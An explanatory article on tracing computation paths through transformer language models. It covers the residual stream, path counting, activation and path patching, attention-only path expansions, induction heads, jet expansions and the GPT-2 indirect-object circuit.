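# Tracing computation paths that skip layers in transformer models

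## How information can pass a layer without being changed by it

Path tracing in transformer models is a group of methods for finding the routes that information takes from a model's input to its output. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, runs through its layers in a fixed order. Each layer adds its result to a running sum, and every later layer receives the whole sum, so layer 2's contribution can reach layer 9 unchanged.

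The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the step from explaining a model to reliably controlling it as an open challenge. Knowing the route information takes at least narrows down which parts of the model to examine.

### From tokens to logits

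A capable language model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. An embedding has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

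Each layer consists of two blocks. The first, the attention block, contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at every position. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at each earlier one, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then sums the values using these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix. A head at the position of "in" can therefore fetch information from the position of "Colosseum". Only attention heads move information between positions. The second block, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) or feed-forward block, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to map it into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another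 matrix to return it to its original size.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Another function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Now write x₀ for the embeddings and f₁, f₂ for what the first two blocks compute. Block 1 does not replace x₀. It adds to it, and so does block 2:

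x₁ = x₀ + f₁(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + f₂(x₁) = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀))

If the model ends after two blocks, the unembedding matrix receives x₂. The x₀ at the front of the sum reaches the output without passing through either block. There is also an x₀ inside the brackets of f₂, so block 2 receives the original embeddings directly, along with block 1's output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and stress that it does no processing of its own.

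A block can only add to the residual stream, but it can add the negative of what an earlier block wrote. The earlier term would then remain unchanged in the sum, but the later term would cancel part of it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in some MLP neurons and attention heads, whose weights look suited to removing old information.

Each block also normalises the stream before using it. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This divisor depends on everything in the stream, so a large contribution from layer 5 can shrink what layer 9 receives from layer 2. For any one input, though, the divisor is a fixed number. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show how to fold the rest of the operation into the next block's weights, and most analyses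 leave normalisation out of their equations.

Some models of 2026 no longer use the plain sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a Kimi Team design in which each layer receives a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with a version that uses fewer computing resources by first summing the outputs within groups of eight blocks. Early information can still reach late layers directly in such a model, but a weight near zero may leave little of it. GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which many path-tracing experiments use, have the plain sum.

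### Counting edges and paths

If any block's output can reach any later block, a diagram of the model needs an arrow for every such pair. That diagram is the computational graph. Its nodes are the model's components, and an edge means that one component's output feeds another's input. A model with three blocks has five nodes, since the input and the output count as well, and ten edges:

| From | To |
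|---|---|
| Input | Block 1, block 2, block 3, output |
| Block 1 | Block 2, block 3, output |
| Block 2 | Block 3, output |
| Block 3 | Output |

A strict assembly line would have only four of these edges. The other six each pass over at least one block.

A path is a chain of edges from the input to the output. At each block, a path either enters the block or bypasses it, so three blocks give 2³ = 8 paths: one that enters no block, three that enter one, three that enter two, and one that enters all three. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) count paths this way for image-recognition networks with the same additive design. They label each path with ones and zeros, so 101 is the path that enters blocks 1 and 3 and bypasses block 2.

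These paths are routes in a graph, and one cannot always split the model's output into a separate term for each path. The expression f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀)) splits into f₂(x₀) + f₂(f₁(x₀)) only if f₂ is linear, and an MLP block is not linear. Small models without MLP blocks do allow an exact sum of paths.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of two blocks each, or 24 blocks. Adding the input and output gives 26 nodes, 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 edges and 2²⁴ paths, or about 16.8 million. Only one path enters all 24 blocks, while about 94% enter between 8 and 16.

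However, researchers usually want to know which head is responsible for an effect, not just which block. Each attention block of GPT-2 small has 12 heads. In every layer, a path can enter one of the 12 heads or none, and then the MLP block or not. That makes 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or roughly 10¹⁷, paths through the model's 12 layers. Testing them all at a million paths a second would take about 3,000 years. This count ignores token positions. Heads carry information between positions, so a longer prompt has many more paths.

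The number of edges grows far more slowly than the number of paths. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) gives the exact figure of 32,491. That total treats a head's query, key and value as separate inputs; with one input per head, it would be 11,611. A computer can test or score this many edges one by one, but there are too many paths to list, so researchers have to search for them, mostly by examining the edges.

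An edge in the graph shows only that one component could influence another. A head often works with just 64 or 128 dimensions of the residual stream, so two heads can use different dimensions and never interact. Elhage and colleagues measure the connection by multiplying the output weights of the earlier component by the input weights of the later one, and they call the products virtual weights. If the product is close to zero, the edge carries almost no information.

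The model alone does not determine its graph. Conmy and colleagues point out that the software keeps one running sum and never computes the long-range edges separately, and that a researcher may choose heads, single neurons or separate token positions as nodes. The choice of nodes determines which influences count as direct.

### Three senses of skipping a layer

Writers on this subject use "skipping a layer" for three different things.

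A path can skip a layer even when that layer runs as usual. In the extreme case, the path enters no block, and Elhage and colleagues call this the direct path. For the Colosseum prompt, it takes the embedding of "in" straight to the logits. It carries nothing from the other positions, so it can reflect only which tokens tend to follow "in". The direct path is more useful after a token like "Barack", where it helps to raise the score of "Obama".

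A researcher can also make the model skip a layer at chosen token positions. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, illustrate this with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They fed the embedding of the name directly into layer 4, and the output of layer 4 directly into layer 8. At the positions of the name, the bypassed layers received values from the same prompt with Bill Gates in place of Merkel. All the layers ran normally at the other positions, such as the final "is", and the model still answered "German".

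A layer may also not run at all. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) treat the layers of a trained model as a library of functions and write a run as a list of layer numbers, which can omit a layer or include it twice. For 71.9% of the maths problems that their models already solved normally, a search found a shorter list that also produced the right answer. Leaving out a single block removes every path through it, which is half of all the paths. Leaving out one layer of GPT-2 small removes two blocks, which would reduce the number of paths from 16.8 million to 4.2 million.

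Evidence for one kind of skipping is weak evidence for another. A layer that contributes nothing at the positions of "Angela Merkel" may be indispensable at the final token. A model may also normally rely on layer 2 but still answer correctly when a researcher disables it, because other components can take over. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over in this way, as a known complication.

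### Testing what a component or path contributes

To find out whether a model uses a path, researchers change something inside the model and measure the effect on its answer. For the Colosseum prompt, a common measure would be the logit difference, the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If this is +4 for "The Colosseum is in" and −4 for "The Louvre is in", an intervention that lowers the Colosseum figure to 0 has moved it halfway to the Louvre figure.

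Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure more than probabilities because components add to logits roughly linearly, whereas adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, an intervention that simply damages the model on the Louvre prompt will lower the logit of "Paris", which looks like progress towards "Rome" on this measure.

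Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another input. Zero is the bluntest replacement because it deletes all the information the component carried, and it may put the later blocks in a state that no real text would produce. The deleted information might include that the sentence is in English and that it concerns a landmark. If the logit of "Rome" then falls, the researcher cannot tell which information mattered.

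Activation patching is more selective. It uses a counterfactual prompt, here "The Louvre is in", that matches the original but has a different correct answer. The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores its internal values. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one value, such as the output of the layer 5 MLP block at the landmark's position, with the stored one, and measures the logit difference once the model finishes its computation. Because both prompts ask in English for the location of a landmark, the method finds components that deal with *which* landmark it is, but not those that behave the same way for both. Patching by position works best if the two names have the same number of tokens.

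The direction of copying determines what a patch tests. Copying Louvre values into the Colosseum run tests necessity. If "Rome" disappears, the answer depended on the value that the patch replaced. Copying Colosseum values into the Louvre run tests sufficiency. If "Rome" appears, restoring that value was enough to produce it. Neither result implies the other. Suppose two heads both bring the location to the final token, and either one is enough. Corrupting one of them changes nothing, so the necessity test misses both, but each passes the sufficiency test. If both heads are required, the necessity test detects them, but the sufficiency test fails when applied to one head at a time.

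A successful sufficiency test also gives little evidence of where the computation took place. A late component in the Colosseum run receives the results of all the earlier ones, so copying its output can restore "Rome" even though most of the computation happened before it. Copying another component's output might have worked equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises presenting whatever a patching experiment finds as *the* mechanism when the experiment hasn't shown that it is necessary or unique.

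Ordinary patching measures a component's total effect, since every later block recomputes its output from the changed value. For block 1, this effect has two parts in the equation for x₂, where f₁(x₀) appears once on its own and once inside f₂. Overwriting only the first copy measures block 1's direct effect on the output, and overwriting only the second measures its indirect effect through block 2. Path patching applies the same idea to any chosen chain of edges. In the Colosseum example, an MLP block at the landmark's position has no direct effect on the answer, because the next-token logits come from the final position. It can affect the answer only through a later attention head.

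Researchers use the term circuit for a set of components and edges that seems to produce a behaviour. They test a circuit as they would a single component, by checking whether removing it destroys the behaviour and whether it can produce the behaviour alone. A circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. With one of their two extraction methods, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

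Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reproduces what the full model does. To measure it for the Colosseum prompt, one would keep the circuit's edges unchanged, replace the values on all other edges with Louvre values, and compare the predictions with the full model's. *MechRL* (2026) uses a score that is 0 for a circuit with no edges and 1 for a perfect match with the full model. Using zeros or averages as replacement values may give a different result for the same circuit. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the choice of replacement values can even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

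A high score reflects only the circuit's output. Mechanistic faithfulness is the stronger claim that the circuit reaches "Rome" by the same steps as the intact model. Matching predictions cannot establish this, because a circuit might reach the right word by a route the model does not normally use.

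## Writing a small model as a sum of its paths

Patching tests a route that a researcher already suspects. For some small models, researchers can use algebra to list every route and calculate its exact contribution. The idea comes from image recognition, where networks used a running sum before transformers existed.

### Image networks as collections of paths

By 2016, researchers were training such image networks, known as residual networks, with over a thousand layers. Veit and colleagues proposed that such a network works more like a collection of shallower networks, one for each path, than like a single very deep one. Their main example, trained to sort small photographs into ten categories, had 110 layers grouped into 54 blocks, and so 2⁵⁴ paths.

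They then deleted blocks from the trained network, leaving the rest of the running sum in place. Removing any single block made no noticeable difference, except for a few blocks that lower the image's resolution. In VGG, an older design in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output, removing any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. Removing ten blocks from the residual network left about a thousandth of its paths and raised its error from about 6% to around 20%. The error also rose gradually as they swapped more blocks, so that some late ones ran before early ones.

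Deleting blocks mostly removes long paths, because a path through many blocks is more likely to include a deleted one. Deleting 10 of 54 blocks leaves about 34% of the paths through 5 blocks, 10% of those through 10 and 0.04% of those through 27, the average length. The network's tolerance of deletions would make sense if its performance depended mostly on the short paths.

To see which paths matter during training, Veit and colleagues measured gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in some value changes the network's error, and training uses gradients to adjust the weights. They picked random paths of each length and passed the gradient backwards along one path at a time, through the chosen blocks and around the others. The size of the gradient at the input fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. They multiplied the average size for each length by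 the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 of the 110 layers. These paths make up 0.45% of the total.

As a check, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that its paths stayed about that short. It misclassified 5.96% of the images, compared with 6.10% for the normally trained network. The difference was not statistically significant.

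In the conference's published reviews of the paper by Veit and colleagues, one reviewer gave a simpler explanation for the deletion results. If each block's output is small compared with the running sum, removing one block changes little, whether or not the paths work independently. The reviewer had found such small outputs in experiments on deep residual networks. Deleting blocks cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

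### Why nonlinear blocks break the sum

Another reviewer objected to writing the model as a sum of paths, because the blocks are not linear. A small example shows what such a sum misses. Let the input be x = 1, block 1 compute f₁(x) = x, and block 2 compute f₂(u) = max(0, u − 1), which is 0 unless its input exceeds 1. Block 2 receives x + f₁(x) = 2 and outputs 1, so the network's output is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

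If we compute the four paths separately, the path that enters no block and the path through block 1 alone each contribute 1. The path through block 2 alone contributes f₂(1) = 0, and the path through both contributes f₂(f₁(1)) = 0. The total is 2, which is 1 less than the model's output. Block 2 produces the missing 1 only when it receives the input and block 1's output together.

The gradient does split exactly, as a third reviewer noticed. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole network is

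(1 + f₁′)(1 + f₂′) = 1 + f₁′ + f₂′ + f₁′f₂′

with one term for each path. In the example, every slope is 1 at the inputs that the blocks actually receive, so the sum is 4. Near x = 1 the network computes 4x − 1, whose slope is indeed 4. The finding about paths of 10 to 34 layers is a finding about gradients, so the objection leaves it standing. It does not establish that those short paths produce the network's output. Even the gradients are not independent of each other: block 2 has a slope of 1 only because both contributions together push it past its threshold.

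### The attention-only transformer

Elhage and colleagues obtained an exact sum by studying transformers with no MLP blocks. Attention is also nonlinear, because a head computes its attention weights from its input. To remove this nonlinearity, one can run the model once, record every head's attention weights, and use them in a second run in place of newly computed ones. Each head then only multiplies vectors by fixed numbers and adds them up, so the logits become a linear function of the input tokens.

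Suppose the model has two layers. Write t for the tokens, E for the embedding matrix and U for the unembedding matrix. Let H₁ be the combined operation of all the heads in layer 1, with their attention weights frozen, and H₂ the same for layer 2. Each layer adds its result to the stream, so

logits = U(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁)Et = UEt + UH₁Et + UH₂Et + UH₂H₁Et

H₁ and H₂ are each a sum over heads. With 12 heads per layer, the formula expands to one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through one head in each layer.

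The direct path, UEt, uses only the current token. A single-head path can also use one earlier token. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting pattern a skip-trigram, which consists of an earlier token, a gap, the current token and the next one. For example, a head might raise the score of "mind" when the current token is "in" and "keep" appeared some words earlier. One can read such patterns from the weights without running the model on any text. However, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each head's table of the effects of earlier tokens on the next one has 2.5 billion entries.

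The algebra also explains why one-layer models make certain errors. How strongly a head attends to "keep" depends on the current token, but what it then adds to the logits depends only on "keep". A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors, though 10 of 12 heads in these models mainly did something simpler, raising the score of whatever token they attended to.

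A two-head path behaves like an extra head, which the paper calls a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. If both heads fetch information from the previous token, the virtual head fetches it from two tokens back. A head that finds the subject of a clause and one that finds the previous clause could together find the subject of the previous clause.

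No single value inside the running model corresponds to the two-head paths, so they cannot be removed by setting a value to zero. Elhage and colleagues measured their importance by running the model several times with frozen attention weights. On one run they saved each head's output but added nothing to the stream, which left only the direct path. On the next they added the saved outputs, which brought in the single-head paths, and saved the new outputs the heads computed from this stream. On a further run they added these new outputs, which brought in the two-head paths. Each group's contribution is the drop in prediction error when its paths are added.

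The virtual heads made little difference in this model. Most of the benefit from attention heads came from paths that pass through a single head in layer 2 and skip layer 1.

Layer 1 is still important. Freezing the attention weights fixes them at the values they had when layer 1 was running, so the measurement leaves out layer 1's influence on where the layer 2 heads attend. That influence turned out to matter most in this model.

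### How two heads form an induction head

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", the name has already occurred once, and the text has just reached another "D". The model should predict "urs". It does so in four steps:

1. At the first "urs", a head in layer 1 attends to the previous token and adds information about "D" to the stream.
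2. In layer 2, the induction head computes a key from the stream at that position. The key now reflects that the token before "urs" was "D".
3. At the second "D", the induction head computes a query from the current token. The query matches the key at the first "urs", so the head attends there.
4. The head copies the identity of the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "urs".

If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

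The attention score expands into paths just as the logits do. Let xᵢ be the embedding at the current position i, xⱼ the embedding at an earlier position j, and pᵢ and pⱼ what the layer 1 head added at each. With M for the product of the query and key matrices, the score before scaling is

(xᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀM(xⱼ + pⱼ) = xᵢᵀMxⱼ + pᵢᵀMxⱼ + xᵢᵀMpⱼ + pᵢᵀMpⱼ

The induction head relies on the third term, which compares the current token with the token before position j. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head affects the later head's keys. A virtual head results from V-composition, in which the earlier head's output enters the later head's values, so the later head moves it too.

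To test this account, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help with such text, but the heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. The weights also fit the account, since the matrix in the third term responds most when the two tokens are the same, and the matrix for copying mostly raises the score of the token it receives.

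A bug in the group's software hid some of the interactions between heads in the first published results. The corrected results show that two of the induction heads also use a layer 1 head that attends to the last several tokens. The previous-token head is as important as first reported.

In step 4, the identity of "urs" goes from the embedding straight to layer 2, skipping layer 1. But without layer 1, the induction head would not attend to the right position. A list of the paths that carry information to the output can therefore omit a component that one of those paths depends on.

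### Extending the sum to nonlinear models

MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In a one-layer transformer, the sum of paths is exact up to the input of each MLP neuron, and the neuron's output affects the logits linearly. The activation function between them is the only step that doesn't split into a sum of paths. In deeper models, a path may pass through many activation functions.

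In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) handle them with a generalised Taylor series. A Taylor series approximates a function around a chosen point, the centre. The zeroth-order version uses only the function's value there. The first-order version adds the slope multiplied by the distance from the centre, and higher orders add curvature. A jet is a Taylor series cut off at a given order and treated as an operation on functions, so its centre can be the output of another block.

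For the second block of a network, one jet has its centre at x₀ and another at f₁(x₀). Both estimate what the block does with its real input:

f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀)) = w · J(x₀) + (1 − w) · J(f₁(x₀)) + remainder

Here J(x₀) is the estimate centred at x₀, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term represents the path that skips block 1, and the second represents the path through it. Repeating this at every block, and again at the final normalisation, gives one term for each of the exponentially many paths, plus a remainder for what they leave out.

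*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, the function max(0, u), always have an exact first-order expansion, provided the weights on the estimates being combined can change with the input. For example, if a ReLU receives contributions of 3 and −1, their sum is 2 and so is its output. A first-order estimate centred at 3 gives 3 + 1 × (2 − 3) = 2, while one centred at −1 gives 0, so putting all the weight on the first estimate reproduces the output.

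An exact total does not determine how to divide the credit between the paths. If the contributions are 1 and 1, both estimates give 2, and so does any mixture of the two estimates. One could credit the two paths equally or give 90% of the credit to one.

An expansion can also miss an effect altogether. Suppose the block from the earlier example has a threshold of 1.5, so that f₂(u) = max(0, u − 1.5). With contributions of 1 and 1, it outputs 0.5. But the function is 0 near u = 1, so a jet centred there gives 0 at every order, and the whole 0.5 is in the remainder. Treating −1.5 as a third contribution and expanding max(0, v) would recover the 0.5, so the result depends on how one divides up the computation.

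Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder need not shrink as the order rises, and they describe their expansions as ways to rewrite a model, not to approximate it. In tests on 100 sentences with several GPT models, the cosine similarity between the expansions' logits and the model's was mostly close to 1, though it varied with model family and size. They can also choose the expansion's weights separately for each input to make the remainder small, so a good match does not show that the model's own computation is divided this way.

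#### The logit lens as a special case

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is a popular way to see what a model would predict partway through its computation. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the residual stream after, say, layer 10, skipping the remaining layers. On the Colosseum prompt, this might show at which layer "Rome" becomes the top candidate.

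In jet terms, the logit lens is the zeroth-order expansion of the final step, centred on the stream after layer 10. It ignores everything that later layers add. The first-order expansion approximates the effect of those additions using the slope of the final step. Chen and colleagues found that higher orders gave more meaningful tokens on GPT-Neo 2.7B, where the logit lens works badly. Some of that improvement may come from what the later layers add, so the improvement is weak evidence that the early layers already held the answer.

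The more recent Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also uses slopes. According to the tutorial *The Jacobian lens*, it measures how small changes at a given layer affect the final residual stream, averages this over many texts, and applies the resulting matrix before the unembedding. The evidence for it is mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated that paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and favors the J-lens over the logit lens in practice. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, one version beat its rival at 7 of 11 layers, but its top choices across all the prompts were only nine different tokens, all generic filler.

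#### Word statistics without any text

A path that enters no attention head depends only on the current token. Evaluating it for every token in the vocabulary therefore produces a table of bigrams, pairs of a token and a likely next token, without giving the model any text. Paths through one head give tables of three-token combinations. Chen and colleagues extracted such tables from the open language models OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B.

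In OLMo-7B, the path through the third MLP block promotes the ending "-ing". Several heads in the first layer also seem to specialise, for example in mathematical text or the phrase "into account". When the researchers disabled these heads, the logits of the matching tokens fell every time, by 0.157 for the mathematical head but only 0.0001 for the "into account" head. The second drop is too small to be much evidence that the head specialises in that phrase. The researchers suggest that other components may do the same job, and that their selection of paths was incomplete.

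They also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which Meta had trained further on human feedback. The score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell from 21.25 to 0, but the probability that the extracted tables gave to toxic word pairs barely changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. On a set of difficult prompts without a leading context, the chat version produced toxic text 23% of the time, against 38% for the original. But with a strongly leading context, the figures were 84% and 88%. The further training seems to have left many toxic associations in place. The tables cannot show how the chat version avoids using them, because they leave out attention and therefore nearly all the context.

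### Paths in a small model with MLP blocks

With a nonlinear model, one can also split only the parts where the split is exact and test the remaining connections by experiment. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) did this with a two-layer transformer with MLP blocks in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. In-context learning means adapting to a pattern in the prompt without changing the weights.

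Their model predicts sequences of ten possible states. A table of probabilities determines which state follows which, and each training sequence comes from one of K such tables. The model can solve the task by memorising the K tables and recognising which one is in use, or by counting which states have followed the current one so far in the sequence. Counting also works for tables the model has never seen.

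The graph has six nodes: the input, two attention blocks, two MLP blocks and the output. The five nodes after the input receive 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 connections, which makes 15 edges. Gibson and colleagues then treated queries and keys as separate nodes. They also split the output of the second attention block into three parts, according to whether the information came from the input, the first attention block or the first MLP block. This split is exact because attention is linear once its weights, and the divisor in the normalisation, are fixed. The result is a graph with 23 edges:

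| Receiving node | Edges |
|---|---|
| Queries and keys, layer 1 | 2 |
| MLP block, layer 1 | 2 |
| Queries and keys, layer 2 | 6 |
| MLP block, layer 2 | 6 |
| Output | 7 |

They replaced the values on one edge at a time with their average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They dropped the edges with little effect and tested the remaining edges together, then added or removed single edges to see whether the circuit was complete.

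With K = 1,024, the model counts transitions with an induction head, but the information takes a different route than in the attention-only model. The queries, keys and values of the second attention block all come mainly from the first MLP block, even though an induction head does not need an MLP.

With K = 32, the model memorises and uses a different mechanism. The first attention block fetches the previous state, and the first MLP block encodes each pair of neighbouring states. The second attention block averages these codes over the whole sequence. This average, which the paper calls a task vector, identifies the table in use, and the second MLP block combines it with the current state to make a prediction. When the researchers replaced the task vector with one from a sequence that followed another table, the model predicted according to that table.

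This second mechanism needs a nonlinear block. If the code for a pair were just the sum of a code for each state, averaging would preserve only how often each state occurs and lose which state follows which.

To study how the induction head forms, Gibson and colleagues removed the MLP blocks and made the prediction a weighted average of four terms: the direct path, one single-head path for each layer, and the two-head path. The model can count transitions perfectly with all the weight on the path that passes only through layer 2, which agrees with the earlier finding that virtual heads matter little. The path through layer 1 alone plays no part in that solution, but it influenced how the model learned it. Early in training, this path gave the strongest push towards attending to the previous state, which the induction head requires.

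The circuits were less clean for memorising models with K = 64 and K = 128. The researchers had to include many more edges to recover the performance, and each added edge brought only a small gain. Replacing the task vector still changed the predictions as before, so the main steps seem to be the same, but even a graph of 23 edges did not always reduce to a small circuit.

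## Testing a suspected path: how GPT-2 picks the right name

GPT-2 small has MLP blocks, so researchers cannot write it out as an exact sum of paths. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used experiments to search for paths instead. They started at the output and worked backwards, testing at each step which earlier heads influence the ones they had already found.

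### The task

The correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object of the last clause. Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification. One can solve it by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. They built prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, putting either name first. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

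The counterfactual prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". The next word should still be a name, but no name appears twice. Substituting values from such a prompt therefore removes the information about which name is repeated while keeping the grammar.

### Path patching in four runs

Wang and colleagues write 7.9 for head 9 in layer 7, counting both from 0, so the layers of GPT-2 small run from 0 to 11. Suppose a researcher suspects that head 7.9 influences where head 9.9 attends, by changing its query. Path patching tests this connection in four runs:

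1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the output of 7.9.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store the output of every head.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but give 7.9 its counterfactual output and freeze all other heads at their values from run 2. Record the query that 9.9 would compute from the resulting stream.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, replacing only the query of 9.9 with the recorded one. Let everything after that compute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

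The connection's score is the logit difference in run 2 minus the logit difference in run 4. Barez and colleagues define an edge's score the same way for any measure of the output. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Freezing the heads in run 3 isolates the direct effect of 7.9 on 9.9. Otherwise, the new output of 7.9 would also change the outputs of the heads in layer 8, which would in turn affect 9.9. With those heads frozen, the change reaches 9.9 by bypassing them in the residual stream. Run 4 restores the original output of head 7.9, so its other effects on the answer are not measured.

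A "direct" path here bypasses attention heads but not necessarily whole layers. The MLP blocks recompute their outputs in run 3, so part of the change may pass through those in layers 7 and 8. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all MLP blocks after the first with averages, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. Their circuit consists only of heads and does not explain what the MLP blocks contribute.

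The four runs also test more than one path from input to output. Head 7.9's counterfactual output depends on everything that fed into that head, and head 9.9's new query can affect the answer through any later component. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, therefore describe path patching as altering a set of paths that share certain edges.

### From the repeated name to "Mary"

To begin the search, Wang and colleagues took the logits as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. They then made the name movers' queries the receivers, which led them to four heads in layers 7 and 8, and continued backwards from there. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

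| Group | Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
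| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies |

One route through this circuit runs from head 3.0 to 7.9 to 9.9 and then to the logits. At the second "John", head 3.0 attends to the first "John" and writes information about its position to the stream. This information skips the heads of layers 4, 5 and 6, and head 7.9 copies it to the final "to". The output of 7.9 makes later heads attend less to "John", the subject (the S in "S-inhibition"). That output skips the heads of layer 8 and enters the query of 9.9, which then attends to "Mary" instead of "John". Head 9.9 adds "Mary" to the stream, and this contribution skips the heads of layers 10 and 11 to reach the logits.

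So the route skips the heads of six layers, though they all still run as usual. Wang and colleagues patched each group of receivers together, so their evidence is stronger for the links between groups than for the individual edges on this route.

The identity of "Mary" reaches the name movers separately, through their values. The researchers took the stream at a name's position after the first MLP block, applied a name mover's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A name mover can therefore copy a name that has passed through only layer 0. This calculation doesn't show whether the name actually bypasses all the layers in between.

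What the S-inhibition heads pass on is mostly a position. To show this, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four heads with their outputs on altered prompts. Using different names in the same positions reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping the positions of the first two names reduced it to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Six such combinations roughly fit the formula

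logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and t is 1 for the original repeated name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the prompt. The position signal seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering only the position information in their outputs had at least 88% of the effect of altering it in the S-inhibition heads, while altering only the name had less than 8%.

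In this circuit, the induction heads' output helps mark where the first "John" is. This is unexpected because in the small attention-only model, such heads copy the token they attend to, which in this prompt would be "went".

The two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging reduces the model's loss when its prediction is wrong. The backup name movers take over when a researcher disables the regular ones.

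### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside it with averages over the counterfactual prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87% of it. They use this comparison to measure the circuit's faithfulness.

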